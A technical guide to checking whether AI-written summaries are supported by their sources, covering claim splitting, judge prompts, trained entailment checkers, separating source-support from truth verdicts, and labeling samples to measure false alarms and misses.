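- *Distill and Align* leaves out statements that information is missing. "The article doesn't mention side effects" is easy to check against the article, and it matters if it's wrong.
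- Claimify drops opinions, such as the word "iconic" in a sentence about the American flag. Nobody can establish whether a flag is iconic, but anyone can see whether the source calls it that.
- Claimify also drops a whole sentence if it has two readings and the context doesn't settle which is meant. A source check should at least report that sentence as unchecked.

### Making each claim stand alone

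Three of the eight Lyon claims contain words that refer to other parts of the summary. For instance, "A quarter of them dropped out" becomes "A quarter of the patients in the trial dropped out." *FaithLens* (2025), a detector of unsupported content, uses a prompt that calls for the smallest change that lets a claim stand alone. One of its examples changes a sentence about what "it" can do for children into one about what poetry can do for them, and leaves the rest almost the same.

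Too little context can change the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson ran a truth check on each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible, and the verdict differed for about one claim in eight. In their example, John Smith argues for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim is only that Smith supports government regulations, a search may find him opposing them in some other industry. For another 7–10% of claims, both versions passed, but the evidence for the extracted version didn't support the one with more context. This is probably less of a problem for source checks because the search stays inside the supplied text, though a large collection of documents can easily mention two people with the same name.

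Adding too much context to a claim causes a different problem. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found that rewriting added more than it should in 1.7% to 9.6% of cases. Its example of a claim that does need more context is "All taxes must be paid by April 15", to which it adds "In the US". The addition helps a truth check, which has to establish which country's taxes to look up, but it could cause a false alarm in a strict source check if the source never names the country. Similarly, if a rewriter expands "Lyon" to "Lyon, France", the strict judge could flag a country that the summary may never have mentioned.

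Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". If only the bracketed words fail the check, Claimify may have introduced the error when it rewrote the sentence.

The rewriter should also work from the summary without seeing the source, so that it doesn't correct errors before anyone checks for them. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) uses the short source "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." If a summary mentions only Jack and then says "He eats an apple," that sentence is false, even though it closely follows the source's wording. A rewriter that has read the source may correct the error by replacing "He" with "John".

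### Finding the relevant passages

The Lyon source is four sentences long, so a judge can read all of it without searching. Most articles and transcripts also fit into a judge's prompt. Longer sources and collections of documents need a search, and some trained models read only a short passage at a time. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, describe how MiniCheck cuts a long source into chunks, scores the claim against each one, and keeps the highest score.

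That works if a single chunk contains all the evidence. The claim that a quarter of the patients dropped out depends on two numbers, 240 and 60. In a long report these could be pages apart and fall in different chunks, and then neither chunk alone would support the claim.

When the search misses a passage, a supported claim looks unsupported. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined written solutions to logic problems in which each step cites the premises it rests on. The cited premises failed to entail 230 claims, but 191 of these (83%) followed from the problem's full set of premises. The reasoning was mostly sound, but the citations were incomplete. A search that returns the wrong passages has the same effect, so it's worth searching again, or showing the judge the whole source, before flagging a claim as unsupported. A missed passage can also hide a contradiction,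 which the checker then reports as a lack of support.

Splitting makes it more important to search well, since each claim needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results when annotators had matched evidence to each part and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. With coarser evidence or unreliable verdicts, splitting could make no difference or make results worse.

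A truth check can always search further, which makes it harder to conclude that nothing settles a claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested this by giving checkers either a small store of selected evidence or a full one. On claims from FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia, one method did about as well with either store when evidence existed, getting 57 of 66 claims right with the small store and 56 with the full one. When the right answer was "not enough information", it got 24 of 34 right with the small store but only 6 with the full one. Given so much text, the checker probably found something that looked like evidence nearly every time, though the full store may really have settled some of those claims. A source check should therefore search only the supplied text, even when more is available.

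### Trained models and instructed judges

The verdict can come from an instructed judge or from an entailment model, such as HHEM or MiniCheck. An entailment model takes no instructions and returns only a score for how well a passage supports a claim. Its training examples determine which inferences it accepts. MiniCheck was trained on synthetic data and a public entailment dataset, while HHEM's training data is undisclosed. A team can't set an entailment model to accept inferences that need arithmetic but reject those that need geography. It can only change the score threshold, which makes the check stricter or looser for every kind of inference.

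A judge follows the rule given in its prompt and can quote the passage it relied on. Volodichev and colleagues compared judges with trained checkers on three benchmarks of whole answers, using nine judges small enough to run on one graphics card. They report F1, which combines the share of bad answers a checker catches with the share of its flags that are right (1 is perfect). The best judge, Qwen3.5-9B, scored between 0.62 and 0.76, and the worst, Command-R7B, between 0.30 and 0.63. The trained checkers scored between 0.58 and 0.72 (MiniCheck) and between 0.56 and 0.66 (HHEM). Among small models, a trained checker is a safe choice, while a judge may be slightly better or much worse.

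Their own method, a third option, applies a simple classifier to the internal activity of a small model as it processes the source and the answer. One version, using a model with 4 billion parameters, beat the best judge on two of the three benchmarks. However, the method needs labeled training examples, and it gives one verdict on the whole answer without identifying the bad claim.

### What the prompts allow

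Judge prompts range from forbidding all inference to allowing a good deal of it. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026), a system for summarizing clinical notes, uses one of the strictest. Its prompt includes the line "DO NOT use clinical knowledge, reasoning, or common sense", and any statement that requires inference fails. Read literally, this rule would fail the claim that a quarter of the Lyon patients dropped out, because the source gives only the two numbers.

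In one example, a note describes a patient who was well until ten days ago, "when he began" to have headaches, and the summary calls the patient a "10-year-old male". The judge flags the whole phrase because the note gives neither age nor gender. The age is invented, but the word "he" shows that the patient is male. A judge that may not infer anything can reject inferences that most readers would make without noticing.

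The prompts of Volodichev and colleagues also bar outside knowledge but allow calculation. Their strict prompt fails an answer for wrong "arithmetic over values in the context" and tells the judge to recompute short answers. In one example, a team scores 10 points in the first half and 21 in the second, so an answer of 24 fails. A well-known fact also fails if the context doesn't support it. Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, use a similar standard to judge facts that a model has extracted from a document. Their judge accepts paraphrase and "direct inference", but the inference must be logical and rest only on the text.

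At the lenient end, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* has a prompt under which the judge passes any claim "reasonably inferable from the supplied context". The claim about France would probably pass, and the one about the anticoagulant might, depending on what the judge considers reasonable.

People who label claims by hand can use a simpler test from the guidelines in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). They put "according to the news article" in front of the summary and ask whether the result is accurate. The added phrase states the attribution that readers of a summary already assume.

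Judges given the same prompt can differ greatly in strictness, as Valjakka and colleagues also found. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* tests OpenAI's gpt-6-sol and several decision models with the "reasonably inferable" criterion. Decision models choose between fixed verdicts and write no text. The table shows results for three of the judges on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth.

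| Judge | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 3.2% | 31.5% | $0.09 |
| jev (decision model) | 14.4% | 20.6% | $0.22 |
| gpt-6-sol | 28.8% | 5.9% | $10.97 |

All three have almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%, but gpt-6-sol flagged sound responses nine times as often as pplx did under the same rule. The cheap models could suit a first pass over a large volume of text, but pplx would miss nearly a third of the bad responses.

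Judges can also pass claims by relying on memory instead of the source. According to *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), some accept statements that are legally correct but aren't in the cited decision.

Claims that a checker flags also need review. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 claims that a checker had rejected as conflicting with European heart guidelines. Many were repeats, so the audit's percentages partly reflect a few frequent claims.

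| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guidelines, and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was right according to another source, and the guidelines didn't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

The 50 claims in the third row are true but absent from the source. Under a source criterion, the checker was right to flag them but should have called them unsupported. For the 37 claims in the last row, somebody has to find out which version is current.

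### Combining the verdicts

Here are the eight Lyon claims under two rules. The strict rule allows paraphrase and arithmetic but no outside facts. The lenient rule also accepts whatever an informed reader of the source would think very likely.

| Claim | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 240 people. | Supported | Supported |
| The people in the trial were over 70. | Supported | Supported |
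| A quarter of the patients dropped out. | Supported | Supported |
| According to the company that paid for the trial, the patients tolerated the drug well. | Supported | Supported |
| The trial took place in France. | Unsupported | Supported |
| The trial tested an anticoagulant. | Unsupported | Supported |
| Chance decided which patients took the drug. | Unsupported | Supported |
| Doctors followed the patients for a year. | Unsupported | Unsupported |
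| Score | 4 of 8 (50%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |

Piya and Beheshti's rule would give 3 of 8, because the quarter would fail too. The splitter also affects the score. If it had kept "240 people over 70" as one claim, the strict score would be 3 of 7, or 43%, for the same summary.

Many checkers reduce such a list to one verdict. In *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), any contradicted claim makes the whole answer contradicted. If no claim is contradicted, any unsupported claim makes the answer unsupported. The Lyon summary therefore fails under both the strict and lenient rules. If the model had left out the sentence about follow-up, the summary would still fail the strict rule but would pass the lenient one with a perfect score, despite the guess about randomization.

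The advantage of this method is that nine good claims can't hide a bad one. Its drawback is that false alarms add up. If each sound claim has a probability *f* of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a sound text with *n* claims gets a flag with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *f* at 3%, a sound summary with ten claims gets a flag about 26% of the time, and one with twenty claims about 46% of the time. To flag only 5% of sound ten-claim summaries, *f* would have to be about 0.5%. In practice, the true rates would be somewhat lower because errors tend to come in groups, since one misread passage can affect several claims. Still, the 28.8% of sound responses that gpt-6-sol flagged may correspond to a fairly low rate per claim.

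A checker can also be right to flag a text but flag the wrong claim in it. Suppose the checker catches 70% of bad claims and a ten-claim summary contains one. The summary gets flagged about 77% of the time, and the extra 7 points come from cases where the checker misses the bad claim but wrongly flags a good one. A reviewer who sees only the overall verdict won't know which claim to look at, and one who sees a flag on the wrong claim may dismiss it and approve the summary. The checker should always show which claims failed.

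The alternative is to report the share of supported claims. A sound text would then score 97% on average with the same checker, whatever its length. This makes the share better for comparing models or tracking one over time. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a single document, since a medical note with one invented dose among twenty claims scores 95%. A model can also raise its score by adding claims that are certain to pass.

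When a checker returns probabilities, the same choice becomes one of how to combine them. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), which tests whether the encyclopedia's claims are supported by its cited sources, takes either the mean or the product of the scores. Ten claims that each score 0.97 have a mean of 0.97 and a product of 0.74. If one of those scores were zero instead, the product would fall to zero, but the mean would fall by only a tenth.

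Tran and colleagues used a third method in a fact-checking experiment, giving each compound claim the verdict that most of its parts received. This method tolerates a few mistaken verdicts on the parts, but it also counts a claim with two true parts and one false part as true, which defeats much of the purpose of splitting the claim.

None of these scores measures omissions. One of the prompts Volodichev and colleagues used includes the rule "Leaving information out does not make it fail." If the Lyon summary had omitted the 60 patients who dropped out, the list would have had one fewer supported claim, and the other verdicts would have stayed the same. The strict score would have fallen slightly, from 4 of 8 to 3 of 7, but cutting the year of follow-up instead would have raised it to 4 of 7. The score therefore depends on which claims remain and doesn't show whether the missing ones mattered.

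Checking claims separately can also miss a false impression they create together. *Extractive is not Faithful* describes a summary about Mount Everest that mentions a trash cleanup and the fact that most climbers don't reach the top. Someone who reads only the summary might think the two are connected. A claim-by-claim check would pass both statements, so a judge or a person has to read the whole summary beside the source to catch the false impression.

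## Keeping the source verdict and the truth verdict apart

A judge told to use only the source can still answer from what it learned in training. Like the legal judges in the previous section, it may mark a true claim as supported when the source doesn't contain it. It may also reject a claim that matches the source because the source is wrong. In both cases, the team gets a truth verdict labeled as a source verdict. This happens mostly on subjects the model knows well.

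This problem predates today's judges. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested models on whether one sentence entailed another. The researchers replaced the first sentence with a random one, so "entailed" was never the right answer. The models were still more likely to give that answer when they had separately identified the second sentence as a known fact.

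### Thirteen judges with the wrong answer key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave judges deliberately wrong answer keys. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, which covers science) and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change. For each question, they replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one, then had GPT-4o write one full-sentence answer to match each reference. The judges were supposed to accept an answer if it matched the reference they were given, even if that reference was false.

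There were two main kinds of wrong reference. Random swaps used an answer of the same type from another question, so the number of University of California campuses might change from 10 to 126. For plausible swaps, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

The table shows results for nine of the thirteen judges on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns break down the results with the wrong reference. "Thinking" marks versions of a model that reason at length before answering.

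| Judge | Accuracy, right reference | Accuracy, wrong reference | Accepted answers matching the wrong reference | Rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 18.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
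| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what a judge would score by rejecting every answer. It rejected 86% of the answers that matched the wrong reference and 85.5% of the true ones, as if an answer had to both be true and match the reference. Other judges tended to accept true answers that the reference contradicted. Qwen2.5 72B passed about 77% of these answers, and the small thinking model passed 76%. GPT-5 made few errors, but most were also of this kind.

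The judges' own knowledge does seem to cause the drop in accuracy. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own mistaken answer as the wrong reference, the drop almost disappeared. It was larger when the wrong reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and smaller for questions whose answers change quickly. GPT-4o's written reasoning also shows this effect. For example, when both the reference and the answer named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked the matching answer wrong.

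Most of these results come from a standard grading template published by OpenAI. Another prompt, closer to the instructions for a strict source check, explicitly told GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference. This reduced the drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1 with random swaps, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 with plausible swaps. The plausible swaps are probably the better guide to real documents, because a person grading by an absurd key might also assume it contained a typing error.

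### Does a stronger judge solve the problem?

Lee and colleagues conclude that all thirteen judges suffer substantial drops and that more capable models don't fix the problem. Their results support the second conclusion only for model size. On SciQ with random swaps, the drop rose from 42 points for Qwen2.5 7B to 58 for Qwen2.5 72B, though on PopQA it fell from 15 to 7.

GPT-5 doesn't fit the conclusion, since its largest drop across four datasets and both kinds of swap was 2.8 points. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways, so the Qwen3 models are better evidence of why. At 30 billion parameters, the drop on SciQ was 49 points for the ordinary version and 14 for the thinking version. At 4 billion parameters, the drops were 44 and 40 points. Training a model to reason therefore seems to help a lot if the model is large enough. Prompting an ordinary model to reason isn't a substitute, since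 asking GPT-4o to think step by step increased its drop on SciQ with random swaps to 66 points.

However, a model that accepts a source it disagrees with may still fill in what the source leaves out. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 39 models in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They gave each model the same question twice, once with a text that contained the key fact and once with that fact removed or changed so that the text no longer answered the question. The model should have declined to answer the second time. On average, Qwen3.6 27B answered anyway 28% of the time without thinking and 57% with it. Most of the other models tested both ways also answered more often with thinking on, although the rate for Qwen3.5 9B fell from 32% to 17%. These models were answering questions, not judging claims, and some of their answers were wrong guesses, not facts from memory. Still,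 the results give reason not to assume that a reasoning judge will notice when a claim adds something true that isn't in the source.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) report more encouraging results in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They ran three judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, on a collection of claim-checking datasets, with and without the source. Balanced accuracy was 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it. The judges did little better than guessing when they relied on their own knowledge, and most of their improvement over guessing came from reading the source. But the researchers hadn't altered the sources to contradict what the judges knew, so the results don't show what Opus 4.8 does when the two conflict.

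### Altering the source to test the judge

A team can turn Lee and colleagues' method into a routine test by changing one fact in a source and checking whether the verdicts change with it. Here are three versions of a sentence about the Lyon trial, with the correct verdicts under a strict rule:

| Source | "The trial took place in France." | "The trial took place in Belgium." |
|---|---|---|
| The trial ran at two hospitals in Lyon, France. | Supported | Contradicted |
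| The trial ran at two hospitals in Lyon, Belgium. | Contradicted | Supported |
| The trial ran at two hospitals in Lyon. | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A judge that relies on memory tends to give the first row's verdicts in all three rows. The second row tests whether it can accept a source that is wrong, and the third tests whether it notices that a fact is missing from the source. The Qwen results suggest that a model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

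*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) compares judges from different companies by planting errors in the answers and leaving the source unchanged. This is easier than changing the source, and it is a good test of whether a judge catches contradictions. But only a change to the source makes the source verdict and the truth verdict differ. An error planted in an answer is usually false as well as unsupported, so a judge that ignores the source can still catch it.

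Accuracy on ordinary sources can't replace this test either. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) proves that a judge comparing text with images could reach any level of accuracy without its verdicts depending on the image at all. A judge could also respond to every change in the image and still always give the wrong verdict. The test therefore has to measure whether the verdicts are right as well as whether they change.

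Some details affect how much the results mean:

- **Change every mention.** If the title still has the old fact, the source contradicts itself. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes replacing an answer everywhere in a set of paragraphs, then asking a model to answer from each version. The model had to give the original answer for the original text and the new answer for the edited one. Of 942 edited texts from one dataset, 683 passed, as did 417 of 674 from another.
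- **Have a person check the edits.** Some of those texts probably failed because they still implied the old answer. Others may have failed because the checking model answered from memory, and in that case the filter removed the very cases that the test needs.
- **Make the changes believable.** *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) includes a table in which Egypt has a population of 12. Anthropic's Sonnet model looked up that figure and Yemen's 25 million, then answered that Egypt had more people, in all three runs. Adding "According to the table below" to the question didn't help. Most people would also suspect a mistake in that table.
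- **Include facts that no model could know**, such as the number of patients in an unpublished trial. If a judge fails only on well-known facts, it is probably relying on memory. If it fails on both kinds, it may be misreading the source, or the search may not have found the edited passage.
- **Score each set of verdicts together.** A judge that rejects everything gets half the individual verdicts right in the first two rows of the table, but it never gets a whole row right.

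The test can be small. If a judge ignores the source in 3% of such cases, a test with 100 altered sources has about a 95% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>). The test is worth repeating whenever the model behind the judge changes, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved so differently under the same prompt.

### Getting both verdicts on purpose

Some checks mix the verdicts by design. In *WinSyn* (2026), a system for evaluating question answering in companies, the judge prompt defines the score as grounding in the retrieved passages, not correctness. Yet the judge must also mark common knowledge as supported. The judge must give the identifier of the supporting passage, or "null" if there isn't one, so a team could later find many of these claims by looking for supported claims marked "null". The prompt that Noonan and colleagues use, described earlier, has no exception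 for common knowledge.

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) has models answer questions about city districts from a supplied brief, then labels each claim in an answer once for where it came from and once for whether it is correct. This gives separate figures for how much of the answer rests on the brief, how often the model misreads the brief, and how often the model is right when it adds claims of its own. A single error rate would combine misreadings with false additions, although a model that misreads its brief needs a different remedy from one that invents train stations. The two labels aren't fully independent, because the brief takes precedence when it conflicts with the world, so a correct fact that replaces an error in the brief counts as wrong.

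To keep the verdicts independent, a team can run the source check first, then use outside evidence to check the truth of every claim the source doesn't support. Claims the source contradicts should also get a truth check, since some will correct errors in the source. The examples below are the four claims that failed the strict check of the Lyon summary in the previous section, plus a claim that corrects the number of hospitals. The truth check can use an atlas, a medical dictionary and the trial registry.

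| Claim | Source verdict | Truth verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial took place in France. | Unsupported | True | The atlas |
| The trial tested an anticoagulant. | Unsupported | True | The dictionary's entry for warfarin |
| Chance decided which patients took the drug. | Unsupported | Not settled | None found |
| Doctors followed the patients for a year. | Unsupported | False | The registry gives six months |
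| The trial ran at three hospitals. | Contradicted | True | The registry lists three |

A strict source check would fail all five claims. With both verdicts, an editor can see that the year of follow-up needs to be removed and that the source itself has an error.

Running the source check first also saves work. In the browser study described earlier, articles supported about 83% of the sentences in their summaries, so only about one sentence in six would need a truth check. But a false claim that the source supports, such as the two hospitals in the original text, would not get a truth check. If the source is an old leaflet or an unfamiliar web page, the supported claims need a truth check too.

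The truth check should not replace the source verdict. Suppose a team releases any claim that passes either check. If the source check flags 90 of 100 false additions and the truth check wrongly confirms a tenth of those 90, only 81 remain flagged. Under this rule, the truth check can reduce false alarms about true additions, but it can't catch a false addition that the source check has passed. Using the same model for both checks increases the risk, because the same factual error could lead it to pass a false claim both times.

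The two checks should also run as separate requests, each with only its own evidence. Kumar and colleagues found that extra material can harm a source check even when it is correct. In checks of news summaries, adding a good reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained by supplying the article. They didn't test encyclopedia entries or search results, but it seems prudent to keep those out of the source check's prompt too.

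For the truth check, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes useful safeguards that a program applies after the judge replies. A verdict of true or false stands only if the judge has identified at least one passage supporting that verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For a verdict of true, the judge must also report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts. If some passages support the claim and others contradict it, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". The program changes any verdict that breaks these rules to "not enough information". These rules make it harder for the judge to rely on memory, though its memory could still lead it to misread a passage.

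### Why true additions are hard to label

In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can give both a source verdict and a truth verdict. Of the 1,336 summaries of news articles in their benchmark, FHSumBench, 501 contain a true addition, 410 contain a false one and 425 contain neither.

The researchers started with summaries that people had already annotated, including those from Cao and colleagues' earlier study of true additions. A program found a name in each summary and inserted a short description from Wikidata, a public database. For false additions, it chose an unrelated description at random. In a summary that mentions a hospital in Belfast, for example, the true addition calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", and the false addition calls it "a city in America".

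The table shows how often GPT-4o put summaries of each kind in the right class.

| Method | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article only | 40.5% | 94.9% | 50.6% |
| Article only, reasoning step by step | 21.8% | 94.4% | 73.4% |
| Article plus background on the names | 25.0% | 97.3% | 68.2% |
| Search of article and background together | 47.7% | 82.9% | 47.8% |
| Search of article first, then background | 43.9% | 82.9% | 65.4% |

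True additions are the hardest to judge because the two verdicts differ, since the claim is true but the article doesn't contain it. A false addition fails both checks, so a judge that confuses the two checks can still give the right verdict.

Qi and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that GPT-4o made on true additions when it reasoned step by step. In 19, it classified the summary as having no addition, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it assumed that the article contained the inserted fact. In nine, it classified the summary as false for lack of evidence, and the other two came from muddled reasoning. In one published example, a summary calls Scotland a "home nation of the United Kingdom". GPT-4o described the phrase as "factual but irrelevant" but then concluded that nothing in the summary departed from the article. The prompt had asked for both verdicts in one reply,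 which probably made such mistakes more likely.

The method in the table's last row is close to the two-stage check described above. It found slightly more true additions than the article-only judge and accepted more of the clean summaries, but it caught fewer false additions. Average accuracy across the three classes rose only from 62% to 64%. Ding and colleagues also saw only a small gain when they gave GPT-5 web pages.

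The "background" wasn't independent evidence either. Only 36% of the names matched an entry in Wikidata, so the researchers had GPT-4o write the descriptions itself. In a sample of 50 descriptions, 94% were accurate. The errors included invented details and descriptions that didn't fit the date of the text, such as one that called Donald Trump a former president for a text from 2016. Descriptions that a judge writes from memory may help it use its knowledge more carefully, but they can't show where that knowledge is wrong.

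The insertions are also artificial. They average about five words, and nearly all are descriptions placed after a name. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to spot this pattern. Random descriptions are often absurd, which may explain why GPT-4o caught 95% of the false ones. Some of the summaries labeled clean may not be, because the researchers describe removing only the false additions from one of their two starting datasets. They also assumed that every article was correct, so FHSumBench can't test cases where a summary corrects an error in its source.

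The researchers also ran the judges on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had collected, where the additions came from the 2020 models themselves. GPT-4o correctly labeled half of the true additions without retrieval, but only 0% and 2% with the two search methods in the table's last rows. The test included well under a hundred true additions, so the exact figures don't mean much, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss. It probably happened because the background described people and places, while real additions are often about events, such as a mayoral election in London that a description of the city wouldn't date.

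Newer judges may do much better, since the strongest model in these tests was GPT-4o. But a model that is good at one kind of check still may not be good at the other. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tests models on finding false statements in text and on finding unfaithful steps in the work of AI agents, and reports that they behave differently on the two tasks. Most of the models scored between 50% and 70%.

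### What a truth check can't settle

The choice of authority can decide a truth verdict, as it did when Valjakka and colleagues' judges failed correct answers for going beyond a short reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to accept wrong answers, so removing the reference isn't a solution. Averaging several judges doesn't remove an error they all share. A team should therefore decide in advance which authority covers which kind of claim, and which one prevails if two disagree. For the Lyon trial, the registry might take precedence over a news report on the number of hospitals, but it wouldn't help check a claim about what warfarin does.

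When good authorities disagree and nobody can say which is right, the verdict should be "conflicting evidence", but judges seem to give it too rarely. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that they pick a side even when their instructions allow them to choose neither. To address this, the paper's prompt for a separate checker has the model assess each part of a claim before reaching an overall verdict. The checker can label a claim "mixed", which also covers claims that are true only once missing context is added.

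Many facts change over time, so a truth verdict needs a date. *Mycelium* (2026) defines factuality as consistency with the state of the world at a particular time, written *W<sub>t</sub>*. For example, a summary of an old article can correctly name the prime minister on the day the article appeared but be wrong about who holds the office today. Checkers should usually test a claim against the facts as of the date it refers to, and record that date with the verdict. A claim that a reader will act on now, such as an interest rate or a drug dose, also needs checking against current evidence.

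Finally, a claim can be correct even when no available text confirms it. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) measured how often this happens with knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between two things, such as a link between Cyprus and English recording that English is spoken there. In a standard test, researchers delete some links and a program tries to restore them. Because the researchers know what they deleted, they can tell whether a restored link is correct and separately check whether any text supports it.

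Kang and colleagues searched 6,040 Wikipedia articles for any article that mentioned both of the linked things, and a separate model judged whether the article stated the link. Depending on the dataset and method, 76–96% of the correct links had no support. For the link between English and Cyprus, for instance, the search found only a mention of King James II of Cyprus.

Lack of support was also little evidence that a link was false. In one comparison with a narrower search, text supported 4% of the correct links and 4% of the incorrect ones. Kang and colleagues nevertheless regard support as a weak sign of truth, because their own method, which accepts only supported links, was right more often than one that generates links from memory (15–21% against 3–14%). But their method also takes its candidates from text, which could account for some or all of the improvement. On the two datasets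 where they report the figure, 24% and 50% of the links their method rejected were correct.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary truth checks. A web search would quickly confirm that people speak English in Cyprus, and the study didn't combine evidence from several articles. Databases also contain many facts that nobody would bother to write in a sentence. But the same difficulty arises with private facts, such as a patient's family history.

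A truth check therefore needs to warn its judge that missing evidence isn't evidence against a claim, the same warning that helped Valjakka and colleagues' judges. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia entries written by a model, makes this a hard rule in its judge's prompt, because judges otherwise label too many claims false.

Published results should list "not settled" claims separately, because counting them as false would penalize a writer for knowing something obscure, and counting them as true would let through inventions that nobody can check. For a single document, the source verdict can help an editor decide whether to keep such a claim. If it is neither in the source nor confirmed elsewhere, it should usually be removed unless someone who knows the answer can vouch for it.

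## Testing the check and setting its threshold

Testing a checker requires claims that people have already judged, and most of the work is in getting reliable labels. Usually, a team writes down the criterion, has two people label the same sample of claims under it, and measures how often they agree. Once the two have settled their disagreements, the team runs the checker on the sample and counts its false alarms and misses separately.

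### Labeling a sample

The written criterion should settle the cases that people are likely to argue about. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 model answers to questions about supplied articles, and includes the instructions given to annotators. The criterion is whether the article supports the answer. Annotators may do arithmetic and look up general terms, but they may not look up particular people, dates or events. One answer called Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar. The article mentioned Docter but not the job, so the correct label was "not mentioned". An answer that repeats the article's mistake counts as supported, even if the mistake is obvious. If two labels fit equally well, annotators choose the stricter one.

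The 18 annotators had two rounds of training, but individually they were right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been about 92% or more, so they probably shared some misreadings. For the first part of the data, the team brought in two more people whenever the first two disagreed, and then another two if there was still no clear majority.

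A smaller team can have its two labelers discuss their disagreements, but it should calculate kappa first, because discussion can hide a vague rule. If kappa is low, the team should rewrite the rule and label a fresh batch.

Agreement between human raters also helps to interpret the checker's score. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge with a "held-out human". It measures how well each rater agrees with the combined rating of the others, then measures the judge against the combined rating in a similar way. On three sets of ratings of software code and its documentation, the best judges from earlier studies scored below the held-out human overall. The method works best with four or more raters, so a team with two labelers can use their kappa only as a rough guide.

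The sample should come from the documents the checker will see, and its errors should be ones that models made unprompted. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a small model as a detector. It was 99.6% accurate on HaluEval, whose false answers a model wrote on request, but 73% accurate on TRIVIA+. Planted errors can still show whether a judge relies on memory, but they can't show how many errors it will miss in ordinary use. Document length also matters, since an instructed judge had an F1 of about 0.71 on articles under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those over 5,000.

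The sample also needs enough bad claims. If 5% of claims are bad, a sample of 400 contains about 20. A checker that misses four of them has a measured miss rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%.

Having a language model write the labels saves time, but it can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues used model-written labels to test one of their judges, whose prompt was the labeling model's prompt plus three examples. The judge agreed with the model's labels 93% of the time and with the human labels 74% of the time. The higher figure is mostly evidence that similar models make similar mistakes.

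### Counting false alarms and misses

A single score can hide a serious weakness. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a detector that flags wrong amounts in financial text. On 50 human-checked examples, 95% of its flags were correct, but it missed 47% of the errors.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are. One detector in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) flagged 57% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. About 85% of its flags were correct, but only because three-quarters of the answers in the test were wrong. If a tenth of the answers had been wrong, about 18% of its flags would have been correct. The false alarm and miss rates don't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in this way, so they are better to carry over from a test to real use.

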